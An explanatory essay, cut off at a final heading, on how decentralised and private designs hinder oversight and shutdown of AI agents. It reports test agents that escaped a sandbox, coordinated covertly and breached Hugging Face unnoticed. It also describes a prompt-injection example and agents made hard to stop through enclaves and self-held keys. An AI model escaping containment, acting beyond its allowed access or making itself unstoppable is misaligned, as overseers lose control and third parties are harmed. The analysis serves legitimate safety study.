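# How decentralisation and privacy conflict with safe oversight of AI agents

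## What oversight, decentralisation and privacy mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software, with little human direction. For example, an agent can book a flight, pay for it and enter the dates in a calendar, whereas a chatbot only lists flights. An agent's mistakes can cost money or leak data before anyone has read its output, so the people responsible for it need oversight, which requires someone who can see what the agent does and someone who can intervene.

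Decentralised and private designs both make oversight of AI agents harder. A decentralised design spreads control so widely that nobody can change or stop the agent alone. A private design keeps the agent's data from everyone except its user. People choose these designs for legitimate reasons, such as fear of surveillance or of a single company's power, but the designs also exclude anyone who would have caught a mistake.

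### A hosted agent and its operator

Usually, a company runs the agent on its own computers and customers reach it over the internet. The company is then the operator, which means the person or organisation that runs an agent and can normally see, change or stop it. For example, ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since replaced with ChatGPT Work, used a browser on OpenAI's machines and took screenshots of web pages to navigate them. OpenAI told users in a help page, *ChatGPT agent*, that it would keep their chats, browsing history and screenshots until they deleted them, and would then remove the material from its systems within 90 days. A limited number of authorised staff and contractors could open this material to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve the company's models.

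Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that whoever runs an agent has access to its inputs and outputs by default, and must deliberately choose not to collect them. OpenAI, for example, chose not to collect passwords, so its system captured no screenshots when users took over the browser to log in.

The same position also gives the operator control over the agent. OpenAI kept a list of websites that the agent could not visit, had it ask for confirmation before high-impact actions, and let the owners of corporate workspaces turn the whole feature on or off, with off as the default. The successor product keeps many of these controls. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, users approve access to websites, follow the agent's progress and review its requests for confirmation. An operator can also close a customer's account, which immediately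 ends the agent's work.

An operator that keeps records can also hand them over to governments. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) limits disclosure to valid legal process and to emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, the company received 75 government requests for the content of accounts in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. It also received 224 requests for other account data and disclosed some in response to 146. In the first half of 2026, requests rose to 146 for content and 620 for other data, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. These figures cover all of OpenAI's services and do not separate agents from ordinary chats.

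### Five jobs

Suppose a company uses a hosted agent to pay its suppliers, and a forged invoice leads the agent to start paying a fraudster. Dealing with this involves five jobs, each requiring different information and a different means of intervening.

Seeing comes first, because somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can act on it. The information needed is the agent's inputs and actions, here the forged invoice and the payment order. The lever is a vantage point, such as the computer on which the agent runs or a service that it uses. Real-time monitoring is checking an agent's activity as it happens, with or without keeping a record. An activity log is a stored record of inputs and actions for later investigation. Some vantage points show much more than others. The operator can see everything, while the bank can see a payment to an unfamiliar account but not the invoice.

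Identifying means finding out that an agent sent the order, which agent it was, and who is responsible for it. This requires an agent identifier, which is a label attached to an agent's actions that shows an agent is involved and may show which one. It also requires a way to trace the label to a person. Banks and websites can encourage labelling by refusing unlabelled agents. If they serve unlabelled agents as readily as labelled ones, a dishonest user has no reason to attach a label.

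Whoever blocks the payment needs to know only the payee, the amount and the rule that applies, but must be able to intervene after the agent decides to pay and before the payment takes effect. A spending limit, a confirmation box or a bank that declines the order can stop the payment at that point.

Stopping ends or pauses the whole agent. A kill switch is any mechanism for quickly halting an agent or cutting off what it needs to act, such as its computer, passwords or money. Whoever uses it must know where the agent is running and whether it has started other agents. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that agents might start copies of themselves as sub-agents, and that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had done so.

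Once an agent has completed an action, such as sending a payment, the overseer's remaining option is to undo it. This requires a record of what the agent changed and how things stood before, and a party with the authority to reverse the change, such as a bank that can recall the transfer or an administrator who can restore a backup.

This list closely matches one from a May 2024 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In the workshop's report, *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) grouped identification, monitoring and logs under "visibility", and interruption, reversal and access control under "control". They listed real-time monitoring under both, since a monitor can raise an alarm or step in. They also noted that giving anyone other than the user visibility and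 control may infringe on the user's privacy and security, to an extent that depends on the design. Their example was how online platforms search for known images of child abuse. The platform compares a digital fingerprint of each photo with a database, so no employee has to look at the photo, but the platform still needs an unencrypted copy of it.

### Who can intervene and who can see

Sight and control are separate, though they are easy to confuse with a hosted agent because one company can do all five jobs, or at least begin them. Chan and colleagues observe that people harmed by agents may understand what is happening and still lack the power to intervene. Control can also exist without sight. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke out of an internal test environment and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human knowing. Hyperdimensional's *On the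 Loose*, a commentary on the incident, notes that the agents' underlying models never left OpenAI's computers, so in the last resort somebody could have shut them down. OpenAI had override power, the practical ability to change or end an agent's operation against its programmed course, but for a time it lacked sight of what the agents were doing.

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the overlap between AI and cryptocurrency technology, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) informally define a decentralised system as one over which no single entity, or small cluster of entities, has meaningful control. No party can therefore control or shut down a decentralised agent alone. Decentralisation is a matter of degree, and labels are a poor guide to it. Some projects advertise an agent as autonomous because it has its own cryptocurrency wallet, but Allen and colleagues reply that an administrator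 can still switch off the servers it runs on.

Privacy concerns who can see information. Advocates often present it together with decentralisation, but a system can have either property without the other. For example, Singh, Lu and colleagues argue in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that billions of personal agents will need their users' private data, and that a decentralised framework is the way to provide it without creating a surveillance state. They concede that anonymity lets malicious participants poison such a system without being held accountable.

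### The technologies

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, are available for anyone to download and run. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or monitor how people use them. Users who run the model on their own hardware or on rented machines also bypass the company that would otherwise host it for them.

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many independent computers keep and check, so that no single computer can rewrite the record or keep a valid payment out of it for long. Owners authorise payments with a private key, a secret number, and whoever holds the key controls the money. Completed transfers are normally irreversible. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written and that nobody can change unless its code allows it. Hu and Rong (2026) stress in *Sovereign Agents* that this applies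 even to the person who put it there. Designers who want to be able to intervene later must write that power into the code beforehand. They can give an emergency power to several guardians, set a quorum (the number of guardians who must agree before using it), or add a time lock, a compulsory delay between announcing an action and carrying it out.

Blockchains remove some ways of controlling an agent, but their contents are public by default, so privacy has to come from other tools. One is end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The companies that carry the message cannot read it. This protects less when the recipient is an agent running on a company's server, because the agent has to read the message to act on it, and the readable text ends up on that server.

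A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, addresses that problem. It is a hardware-protected part of a computer, designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. A cloud company can run an agent inside one without seeing the agent's data. Allen and colleagues report that using an enclave on Nvidia's hardware slowed a small language model by less than 7% and a larger one by almost nothing. Before sending anything secret, users can check which code the enclave is running through remote attestation, a signed statement from the enclave. However, the enclaves now common in data centres are not designed to resist an attacker with physical access to the machine, and users must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

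A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent's owner could use one to show that a payment was below a limit without disclosing the amount. Such proofs rely on mathematics and need no trusted chip, but they take a great deal of computation for AI models. Allen and colleagues cite proving times of around a minute for models with about 18 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Both attestations and zero-knowledge proofs can support safety checks on private systems, within limits.

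Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs work equally well in centralised and decentralised systems, which is the clearest evidence that privacy and decentralisation vary independently. The table shows the four combinations from the standpoint of people other than the agent's user.

| | Others can see what the agent did | Others cannot see what the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| One outside party can intervene | Hosted with logs. The operator can watch, block and stop the agent, and can search its records afterwards. | Hosted without logs. The operator can still block and stop the agent, but has no record to search. |
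| No outside party can intervene alone | Public blockchain agent. Anyone can follow its transactions, and nobody can halt them unless the code allows it. | Agent in a secure enclave, or on the user's own machine. Outsiders see only what reaches their own services. |

Real systems fit these cells loosely. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page describes a "hosted without logs" arrangement, in which qualifying organisations can have the company retain none of the data they send through its API. An operator that keeps no records may still monitor activity as it happens. Running the hosted model inside an enclave would prevent that monitoring too, but the operator could still turn off the server.

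Observers can see where a public blockchain agent sends money, but not why. Every computer on a blockchain has to repeat every calculation, so a large AI model is far too expensive to run there and normally runs somewhere else, out of their view.

### Two example systems

The treasury agent and the private assistant are hypothetical, but existing technology is enough to build either. Both belong in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, though for different reasons.

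The treasury agent manages $1 million on a public blockchain for an online organisation whose members vote on its affairs. The agent runs inside a secure enclave on a rented computer, where it generated the private keys to the funds. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which nobody, including whoever deployed the agent, can extract the keys, inspect the agent's internal state or sign in its place. This prevents a treasurer from stealing the money and rivals from reading the agent's plans. However, if somebody tricks the agent into making bad payments, the members can see the money leave but can't find out why or stop the next transfer.

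The owner of the rented computer could cut the power, because an enclave protects against reading and tampering but doesn't keep the machine running. That would stop the agent, but it would also leave whatever remained of the $1 million behind keys that no person has, unless a second enclave could take over the keys or a smart contract offered another way to the funds. Agents of roughly this type already exist. Hu and Rong describe Spore.fun, a platform where agents running in enclaves issue their own digital tokens and spawn new agents, and where even the deployer, acting alone, cannot control or end them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats agents that pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement as a near-term possibility.

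The private assistant is an open-weight model that runs on its user's computer and has access to the user's email and payments. Its instructions, drafts and reasoning all stay on that machine. It is not strictly a decentralised agent, because the user alone operates it and can close the program or change the passwords at any time. Everyone else has little control over it. The model's developer can neither see the assistant nor recall it. The bank and the email provider can see the payments and messages that pass through their systems and can lock those accounts, but they may not know that an agent is using them.

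OpenAI described to its users an attack in which an agent researching restaurants comes across a malicious comment on a web page. The comment directs the agent to fetch a password-reset code from the user's email and send it to a hostile website. OpenAI monitored its hosted agent for such attacks, but warned that its safeguards did not remove all the risk. No company monitors the private assistant, so the user would have to notice the attack, even though they installed the assistant partly to avoid reading all their email.

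## Deciding whether an agent should have a central operator

Neither the treasury agent nor the private assistant has an outside operator. Whether that is wise depends on what an operator might do wrong, what the agent might do wrong, and which would be harder to correct.

### The case for removing the operator

The access an operator needs to stop a bad payment is often enough to make one. Theft is the obvious fear when an agent holds money, because an operator that controls the keys can empty the account. An operator can also spy on its users, or censor them by closing the accounts of those whose business or politics it dislikes.

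Even an honest operator is a risk. Attackers who break into its systems gain its powers over every customer's agent. Governments can order it to hand over records or cut someone off. The operator can also go bankrupt, suffer an outage or withdraw the model the agent depends on. Blockchains can be more reliable, but not always. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other blockchains have had several.

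Customers also struggle to check that an operator is keeping its promises. Allen and colleagues write that organisations quite often claim to run one program while people suspect them of running another. Remote attestation can show customers which program is running without removing the operator.

### What builders say they want

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) held 13 interviews for *Trustless Autonomy* with developers, founders and researchers who had experience of deploying decentralised agents. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered why they had deployed the agents, the technical obstacles, and what would happen if something went wrong. The team also analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 summit about agents on Ethereum, a large blockchain. One member of the team sorted the transcripts into themes and the others reviewed the result.

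Trust was the main motive, but the interviewees meant different things by it. One developer thought that AIs would not trick people as humans do. Another said that investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can sell all its holdings at once and crash the price. A third said that people who deposit money with an agent need to know that nobody has built a back door into it, and that the only way to assure them was to run the agent in an enclave and prove each decision cryptographically. Other interviewees distrusted any system that a single company could edit.

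Some of the attractions were more practical. The creator of a social app liked that anyone could check on the blockchain whether an agent had paid out what the members voted for. They also pointed out that an agent can keep carrying out a policy as people come and go, without anybody getting up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

The interviewees disagreed on what a decentralised agent is. One manager objected that the models do not run on a blockchain and that most interaction happens on centralised platforms. A developer described an agent that ran entirely inside an enclave and whose creator was locked out of its email and social media accounts. Yet the same developer's company offers a product that leaves someone in control, since customers choose whether one key holder, several key holders, or an organisation's members by vote may authorise updates.

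Hu and colleagues' study is decent evidence of what builders believe, though it only weakly supports those beliefs. They interviewed 13 people, which is enough to show which motives exist but too few to show how common they are. They found interviewees by emailing known developers and asking for referrals, and they acknowledge that this tends to produce people with similar backgrounds. Five of the 13 worked for or had founded companies that supply decentralised infrastructure, so they had a commercial interest in the remedy they recommended. The researchers left for future work the views of other stakeholders, who would include people who had lost money to an agent.

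### How protection from tampering becomes protection from correction

Hu and colleagues find a paradox in these designs, which the treasury agent illustrates. The members fear a dishonest treasurer, so they put the agent in an enclave where no human can alter it. The enclave ensures that the agent's code runs as written, but not that the agent makes good decisions. The code relies on a language model, and language models make mistakes, invent facts and can follow instructions that strangers plant in the material they read.

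An attacker therefore doesn't need to break into the enclave and can instead send the agent a forged invoice. According to one interviewee, this kind of attack has already happened on Spore.fun, where adversaries flooded an agent's social media feed with posts about a token until the agent believed it owned the token.

The operator of a hosted agent could correct its memory or shut it down, but the treasury's members can do neither, because the enclave blocks well-meant repairs as well as theft. They could have built in a kill switch, but somebody would have to hold it, and others could bribe, hack or threaten that person. Hu and colleagues conclude that a kill switch defeats the purpose of the design, since it restores the need to trust humans, which the members were trying to avoid.

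That conclusion seems too strong. A person can have the power to pause an agent without being able to spend its money, and relying on them not to pause it without good reason requires much less trust than giving them control of $1 million. Several interviewees proposed compromises of this kind, such as human counsellors who could veto unusual actions, or a group that could freeze an agent. Hu and colleagues themselves end by calling for flexible fail-safes. Part of the paradox remains, because any power to intervene requires some trust in whoever holds it, though how much depends on the power.

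### What cryptocurrency adds to the danger

An unreliable agent can do more damage if it holds cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) illustrates this with an agent whose user tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. The agent decides that the best way is to launch a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Marino and Juels identify three sources of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity, that would be absent or weaker if the agent had an ordinary bank account.

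Autonomy in this sense means that nobody may be able to prevent or reverse what the agent does, because a blockchain has no bank to step in. If an agent set up a pyramid scheme on a blockchain, the scheme would stay there and could go on taking money from victims after the agent had stopped running. Honest mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong address, may also be impossible to reverse.

An agent can act anonymously on a blockchain because addresses carry no names and anyone can create as many as they like. Investigators who found the pyramid scheme might not be able to trace it to the agent that wrote it, or even tell whether a human had written it. They would then not know what to shut down, and the agent could launch another scheme.

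Automaticity means that a smart contract pays out as soon as its conditions are met, so strangers can work for an agent without having to trust it. In Marino and Juels's example, the agent bets on the deaths of political figures and then offers a bounty for their assassination. The killer would not have to worry about the client refusing to pay, and might not know that the client was software. In a more ordinary case, the agent might rent computing power from honest sellers who don't know who their customer is.

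This is a position paper and its scenarios are hypothetical. Marino and Juels also list several reasons why the danger may be smaller than they suggest. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can check their customers' identities, and the public record of transactions sometimes reveals who made them. The issuers of major stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, can freeze funds. Ethereum has rolled back its history at least once. An agent could learn to avoid some of these controls, but it would have to keep avoiding them for as long as it wanted to spend the money.

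Keeping an operator does not remove these dangers, because they come from the blockchain. A company could shut down a hosted agent that had published a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, but it could not withdraw the contract. An operator is useful because it can stop the agent before it publishes anything, or at least before it publishes a second scheme. Marino and Juels warn that if the agent is decentralised too, there might be no way to take down either the contract or the agent.

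### The Hugging Face incident

Having an operator did little good at first in July 2026, when OpenAI failed for more than a week to notice that its agents were attacking another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws and intended the agents to work without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

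Agents that were stuck on these tasks got around their restrictions, set up a shared message board and searched elsewhere for answers. Their search led them into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and no human directed the attack. METR, a research institute that investigated the incident, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

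The agents obtained credentials for several of Hugging Face's services and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and said similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

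The timeline suggests that having a central operator is not enough. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected system and testing resumed, but the people leading the response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Hugging Face then detected the intrusion itself, went to the police and announced the attack on 16 July, still not knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its models to the attack the next day.

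OpenAI already had a monitoring system but had not been running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had also left off other safeguards that it applies to its products, because it wanted to measure the models' capabilities. When it later ran the tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more.

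As the operator, OpenAI could do a great deal once it understood what was happening. It stopped the tests, quarantined the research model's parameters and suspended much of the research in which models could run code or reach the internet. In its first disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged that stricter controls would slow its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one form of training for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. It attributes the slowdown to the incident and to the hacking abilities of a forthcoming model. OpenAI's largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

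OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly and made monitoring compulsory whenever its more capable models use tools in this kind of training or in tests. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

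For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They could do this because the agents had an identifiable operator with premises to visit. If the same agents had been running in enclaves on rented machines around the world, Hugging Face could have defended its own systems but might have had nobody to ask to switch the agents off.

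The incident is therefore a good reason not to rely on an operator alone, but a poor reason to remove operators. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay contained, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. These were tests of an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, so they do not show how often ordinary hosted agents escape.

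The incident also gives advocates of decentralisation some support. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack using leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials in-house. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it. However, Hugging Face operated the model itself, so it gained the independence it needed from another company's rules without giving up its own ability to stop the model.

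### How autonomous crypto agents are in practice

If many agents already run without an operator, their record should help settle the argument. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, looked for such agents in the cryptocurrency markets. Their affiliations include Stanford University, the investment firm Pantera Capital and the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), the research group behind Allen and colleagues' survey. They began with more than 1,900 crypto projects that carried an AI label and classified 1,035 of them as trading or investment agents. They then chose ten for closer study, favouring large projects while covering a range of strategies, and their finding about autonomy rests on those ten.

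Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money. Two followed passive strategies, such as moving deposits to wherever they earned the most interest, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Yu and colleagues could not confirm that any of the ten traded autonomously. For the four with public blockchain addresses, the researchers could see what the agent's account had done but not whether software or a person had initiated it. Every project in the sample had an identifiable team or a member-run organisation behind it.

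Yu and colleagues also interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol, two leading platforms for building such agents. People had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals, but its team said most were basic connections to other services and few could do anything advanced. The ElizaOS team said language models could not trade well without human insight.

Yu and colleagues make clear that the ten projects are not a representative sample, and failing to confirm that an agent is autonomous does not prove that a person is running it. The survey of projects also stops in November 2025, before OpenAI began training the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, so newer agents may be much more capable. Still, there seems to be no better study. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (October 2026) calls it the most systematic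 audit of the category to date.

If the sample is representative, truly unstoppable agents are rare, and most of the harm that Marino and Juels describe has yet to happen. Some investors may also be paying for an agent with no operator and getting one with a hidden operator. That would be worse than having an open operator, because a hidden one could still steal from them, and nobody would have accepted responsibility for stepping in when the agent went wrong.

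The prices of agents' tokens also give reason to doubt that an agent with its own keys protects investors from dumping. Yu and colleagues examined eleven agent projects with a total of 925,323 token holders. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their peaks, and the holders had collectively lost $191.7 million. Among the wallets that made money, the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains, which Yu and colleagues consider consistent with insiders and large early investors taking most of the value. An agent that holds its own keys can stop a treasurer from selling the treasury's assets, but it can't stop early buyers from selling their own tokens.

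Designers also cannot assume that removing the operator will save money. Allen and colleagues conclude that rigorous, direct cost comparisons between decentralised and centralised AI are still lacking, because the industry has concentrated on showing that decentralised training of large models is feasible. They make the same criticism of cryptocurrency payments by agents. A fair comparison would also need to include the cost of oversight. A decentralised agent that nobody monitors will look cheaper than one with monitoring like OpenAI's, partly because it leaves out the cost of monitoring.

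### Choosing which powers to give up

An operator can have several powers over an agent, and a designer can separate them. It is therefore more useful to identify the particular abuse that users fear, and look for a measure that prevents it while leaving somebody able to intervene, than to ask whether the agent should have an operator. The table gives a plausible measure for each abuse.

| Feared abuse | Narrower measure | Power that somebody keeps |
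|---|---|---|
| Theft | Let only the agent sign payments, or use a smart contract that pays only approved recipients | Pausing payments |
| Spying | Host the agent in an enclave and keep no logs | Switching off the server |
| Hacking of the operator | Require several parties to approve any intervention | Intervening jointly |
| Failure of the operator | Arrange a backup operator in advance | Intervening through whichever operator is working |
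| Censorship | Let users move the agent to another host | Refusing to host the agent |
| Coercion | Divide the powers among parties in different countries | Intervening jointly |

These measures deal fairly well with theft, spying and failure, because an operator can switch off a server without being able to take the money or read the user's email. Censorship and coercion are harder to prevent. Anyone who can stop a harmful agent can also stop a useful one, and a government can order them to do it. Dividing that power among several parties makes such an order harder to enforce, but it also slows justified interventions.

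When the main fear is censorship or coercion, the designer has to weigh that risk against the worst thing the agent could do if nobody could stop it. A campaigner under a hostile government might reasonably want an unstoppable agent that only republishes a fixed set of banned documents. The case for making it unstoppable would be much weaker if the agent could also spend money or choose what to publish, since it might then fund a fraud or expose a source.

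The treasury's members mainly fear theft, so they don't need to go that far. They could make sure no human holds the keys and still let three of five elected members pause payments. Three dishonest members could then freeze the money for a time but not take it.

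## Finding who can still see or stop the agent

While designing the agent, the treasury's members can choose which powers to keep. Someone who joins later or loses money to the agent has to work out who can intervene in a system already running. The best way to start is to list everything the agent needs to keep working.

### Making the list

The simplest method is to follow one action from start to finish. Suppose the treasury agent pays a supplier. An email provider delivers the invoice, a rented computer runs the agent's program, and a language model decides whether to pay. A data service supplies the exchange rate, an internet provider carries the signed payment, and a blockchain records it. Each of these is a dependency, and the list should also include things the agent needs only occasionally, such as money for next month's rent on the computer.

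The next step is to ask who controls each dependency, what they can see, what else would stop if they cut the agent off, and how quickly the agent could find a replacement. A hosting company that turns off its machine will stop an agent that has nowhere else to run, but will only delay one that has a copy elsewhere. An agent that loses its exchange-rate feed might stop, or it might go on paying suppliers at last week's rate, so it is worth trying each cut on a copy of the agent that has no real money.

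CSET's *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026) examines the same problem from the perspective of governments that might order a shutdown. It describes several "intervention levels", from the hardware that runs an AI system to the networks that carry its messages. Each level has one or more owners, who have the technical ability to carry out a shutdown there and may not be the AI's developers. The possible actions at each level range from narrow to broad. A network company might block a single address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre might disconnect one chip or the whole building.

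Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone ordering a shutdown needs to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who can do that and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider may only have to cut off their access, but an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once. When Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, it still didn't know where the attack was coming from. Finding contacts for each dependency in advance would save time in an emergency.

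### The layers beneath an agent

Hu and Rong ask who can decisively intervene when an agent must stop or change. To answer this, they divide the technology beneath a decentralised agent into six layers.

The bottom layer is the physical network of cables, wireless equipment and data centres. Telecommunications companies own and operate it under national law, so a government can order them to disconnect a building. But the network has so many alternative routes that no single cut disables it. The next layer up consists of the internet protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data. An internet provider can see where encrypted traffic is going but not what it contains. The provider can block an address, but the agent may be able to use another.

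The blockchain is the third layer. Changing or halting a smart contract in a way its code doesn't allow would take the agreement of a large majority of the validators, the thousands of computers that check transactions. Halting the whole blockchain would also stop everyone else's payments.

The fourth layer is a decentralised computing market, such as Phala Network or io.net, where strangers rent out their hardware for cryptocurrency. Smart contracts match each job with a machine and pay its owner, who can turn the machine off at any time. However, if the job runs in a secure enclave, the owner cannot tell what it is and may not know that the machine is hosting a harmful agent. The enclave is the fifth layer, and even the chip's manufacturer cannot access it remotely. The top layer is the agent itself, with its model, memory and private keys.

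Hu and Rong use "infrastructural hardness" for the degree to which these layers resist intervention, and list six properties that increase it:

- Many computers in different places run the agent.
- Only the agent holds its keys and passwords.
- Changing the system's rules requires widespread agreement.
- The agent has enough resources to do without any one provider.
- Nobody can alter its code after launch.
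- Earlier choices limit later changes.

The treasury agent would have a mixed score. It holds its own keys and has plenty of money, but it runs on a single computer.

Hu and Rong argue that the parties a regulator might approach at each layer are technically unable to obey an order aimed at particular content. A cable company cannot pick out one agent's encrypted messages, and a machine's owner cannot inspect an enclave. This is a good argument about narrow interventions but a weaker one about broad ones, since the owner can still unplug the machine. Privacy therefore often makes the power to stop an agent cruder rather than removing it, because people who cannot see which job is causing harm have to stop several. Hu and Rong also accept that parties acting together may manage what none could do alone, and that an agent's need for money and computing power gives others some leverage over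 it.

### Why decentralisation is usually partial

The six layers leave out some of the places where an agent is easiest to stop. Hu and Rong assume that the model runs inside the enclave, but many agents query a model on another company's computers, and they may also need a social network account or a market data feed. Hu and Rong mention an "application layer" outside their original six when they discuss an agent that posted on X.

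An agent generally needs all of these dependencies at once, so someone who wants to stop it can target whichever one has no substitute, without getting past the enclave that protects its keys. One game developer told Hu and colleagues that most agents today would collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or their access to outside services. An agent whose entire logic sat in smart contracts would be harder to stop, because that might mean pausing the whole blockchain. Two other interviewees thought that people could deactivate agents by removing their support.

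Hu and colleagues point out that a company supplying a model over the internet can halt an agent instantly by banning its account or retiring the model. Builders can avoid this by using an open-weight model, but they then need a computer powerful enough to run it, and whoever owns that computer can turn it off.

Giving the agent a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't solve this problem. Allen and colleagues argue that claims about "autonomous" wallets confuse intelligence autonomy, execution autonomy and automation. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and execution autonomy if it can resist tampering, censorship and shutdown. Of these, a wallet provides only automation, which lets the agent pay for things without a human approving each payment. Software can do the same through ordinary financial services.

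A very clever agent can therefore be easy to switch off, while a simple smart contract may be almost impossible to stop. A wallet can replace a bank that would have been able to freeze the agent's account, but it doesn't make the agent's computer or model any harder to monitor or shut down.

### Four deployed agents

Truth Terminal became famous in 2024 as an AI that had made itself a millionaire. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it from Llama, an open-weight model, and gave it an account on X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Crypto traders created a token inspired by its posts, and the token peaked at a total value of $1 billion. Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing its account and wallet independently.

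Ayrey's own description suggests that Truth Terminal was much less independent. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview by the Collective Intelligence Project, he explained that he chose among the model's possible continuations and steered it towards novel ones. He also checked its responses before posting them, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. He could therefore silence it by not posting its responses, and X could suspend its account.

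It is less clear who controlled the money. An unsigned article, All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, reported that withdrawals from the wallet needed the approval of both Ayrey and a council. If so, either could block a payment. Ayrey also considered setting up a charitable trust whose trustees would hold the agent's assets and guide its development, which would have put more people in charge of it.

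Freysa had the narrower job of deciding whether to release a prize of about $50,000 to people who tried to persuade it. Hu and Rong report that humans could not override its decisions except by persuading it, and they take this as evidence that an agent can be sovereign within one domain. However, someone who cannot overrule an agent's decisions may still be able to turn off the computer it runs on. Hu and Rong describe Freysa's control over the prize but not who hosted the agent or supplied its model, so their account is weak evidence that nobody could stop it.

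Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, which develops blockchain infrastructure, built the agent TEE_HEE and wanted to show that no human was secretly writing its posts. They ran it in an enclave that generated the private key to its wallet and never released the key. The X account was harder to hand over to the agent, because the developers had set it up and knew the password.

The program in the enclave first prompted the developers for the password to an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it generated. It then logged in to X through a browser, changed the X account's password, and linked that account to the email address it now controlled. It removed any phone number and connected apps and ended all existing sessions, so that the developers could not use them to get back in. Finally, it obtained a digital token that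 let it post without the browser, and then posted every 30 minutes.

The enclave could produce an attestation containing the account's name only after it had reset the password. The public could compare this attestation with the agent's published code. This was good evidence that the developers no longer had the password, but someone might still have been able to influence or stop the agent.

Nous Research had set the enclave to reveal the account's credentials to the administrator seven days after launch. The administrator could then recover the account or pass it to another agent. The builders could also unplug the single machine on which the agent ran. Several outside companies had power over the agent too. X could suspend the account, and the email provider could presumably have reset the mailbox password. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to language models, supplied the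 agent's answers, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. OpenRouter could have changed what TEE_HEE posted by altering those answers, without breaking into the enclave.

Spore.fun, where agents issue their own tokens and spawn new agents, went further by spreading the agents across Phala's network of machines. Hu and Rong consider this close to maximum sovereignty. But a developer told Hu and colleagues that the platform had a built-in rule for shutting down agents whose tokens kept losing value. The agents also depended on people continuing to buy their tokens.

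Judging by these reports, Truth Terminal was the easiest to stop, because a person had to select its posts. TEE_HEE's developers were locked out of its accounts for a week but could still turn it off. Only Spore.fun came close to having nobody who could stop an agent at will. The reports mostly describe how the agents were first set up, and the builders may have changed those arrangements since.

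### Whether an agent could pay for itself

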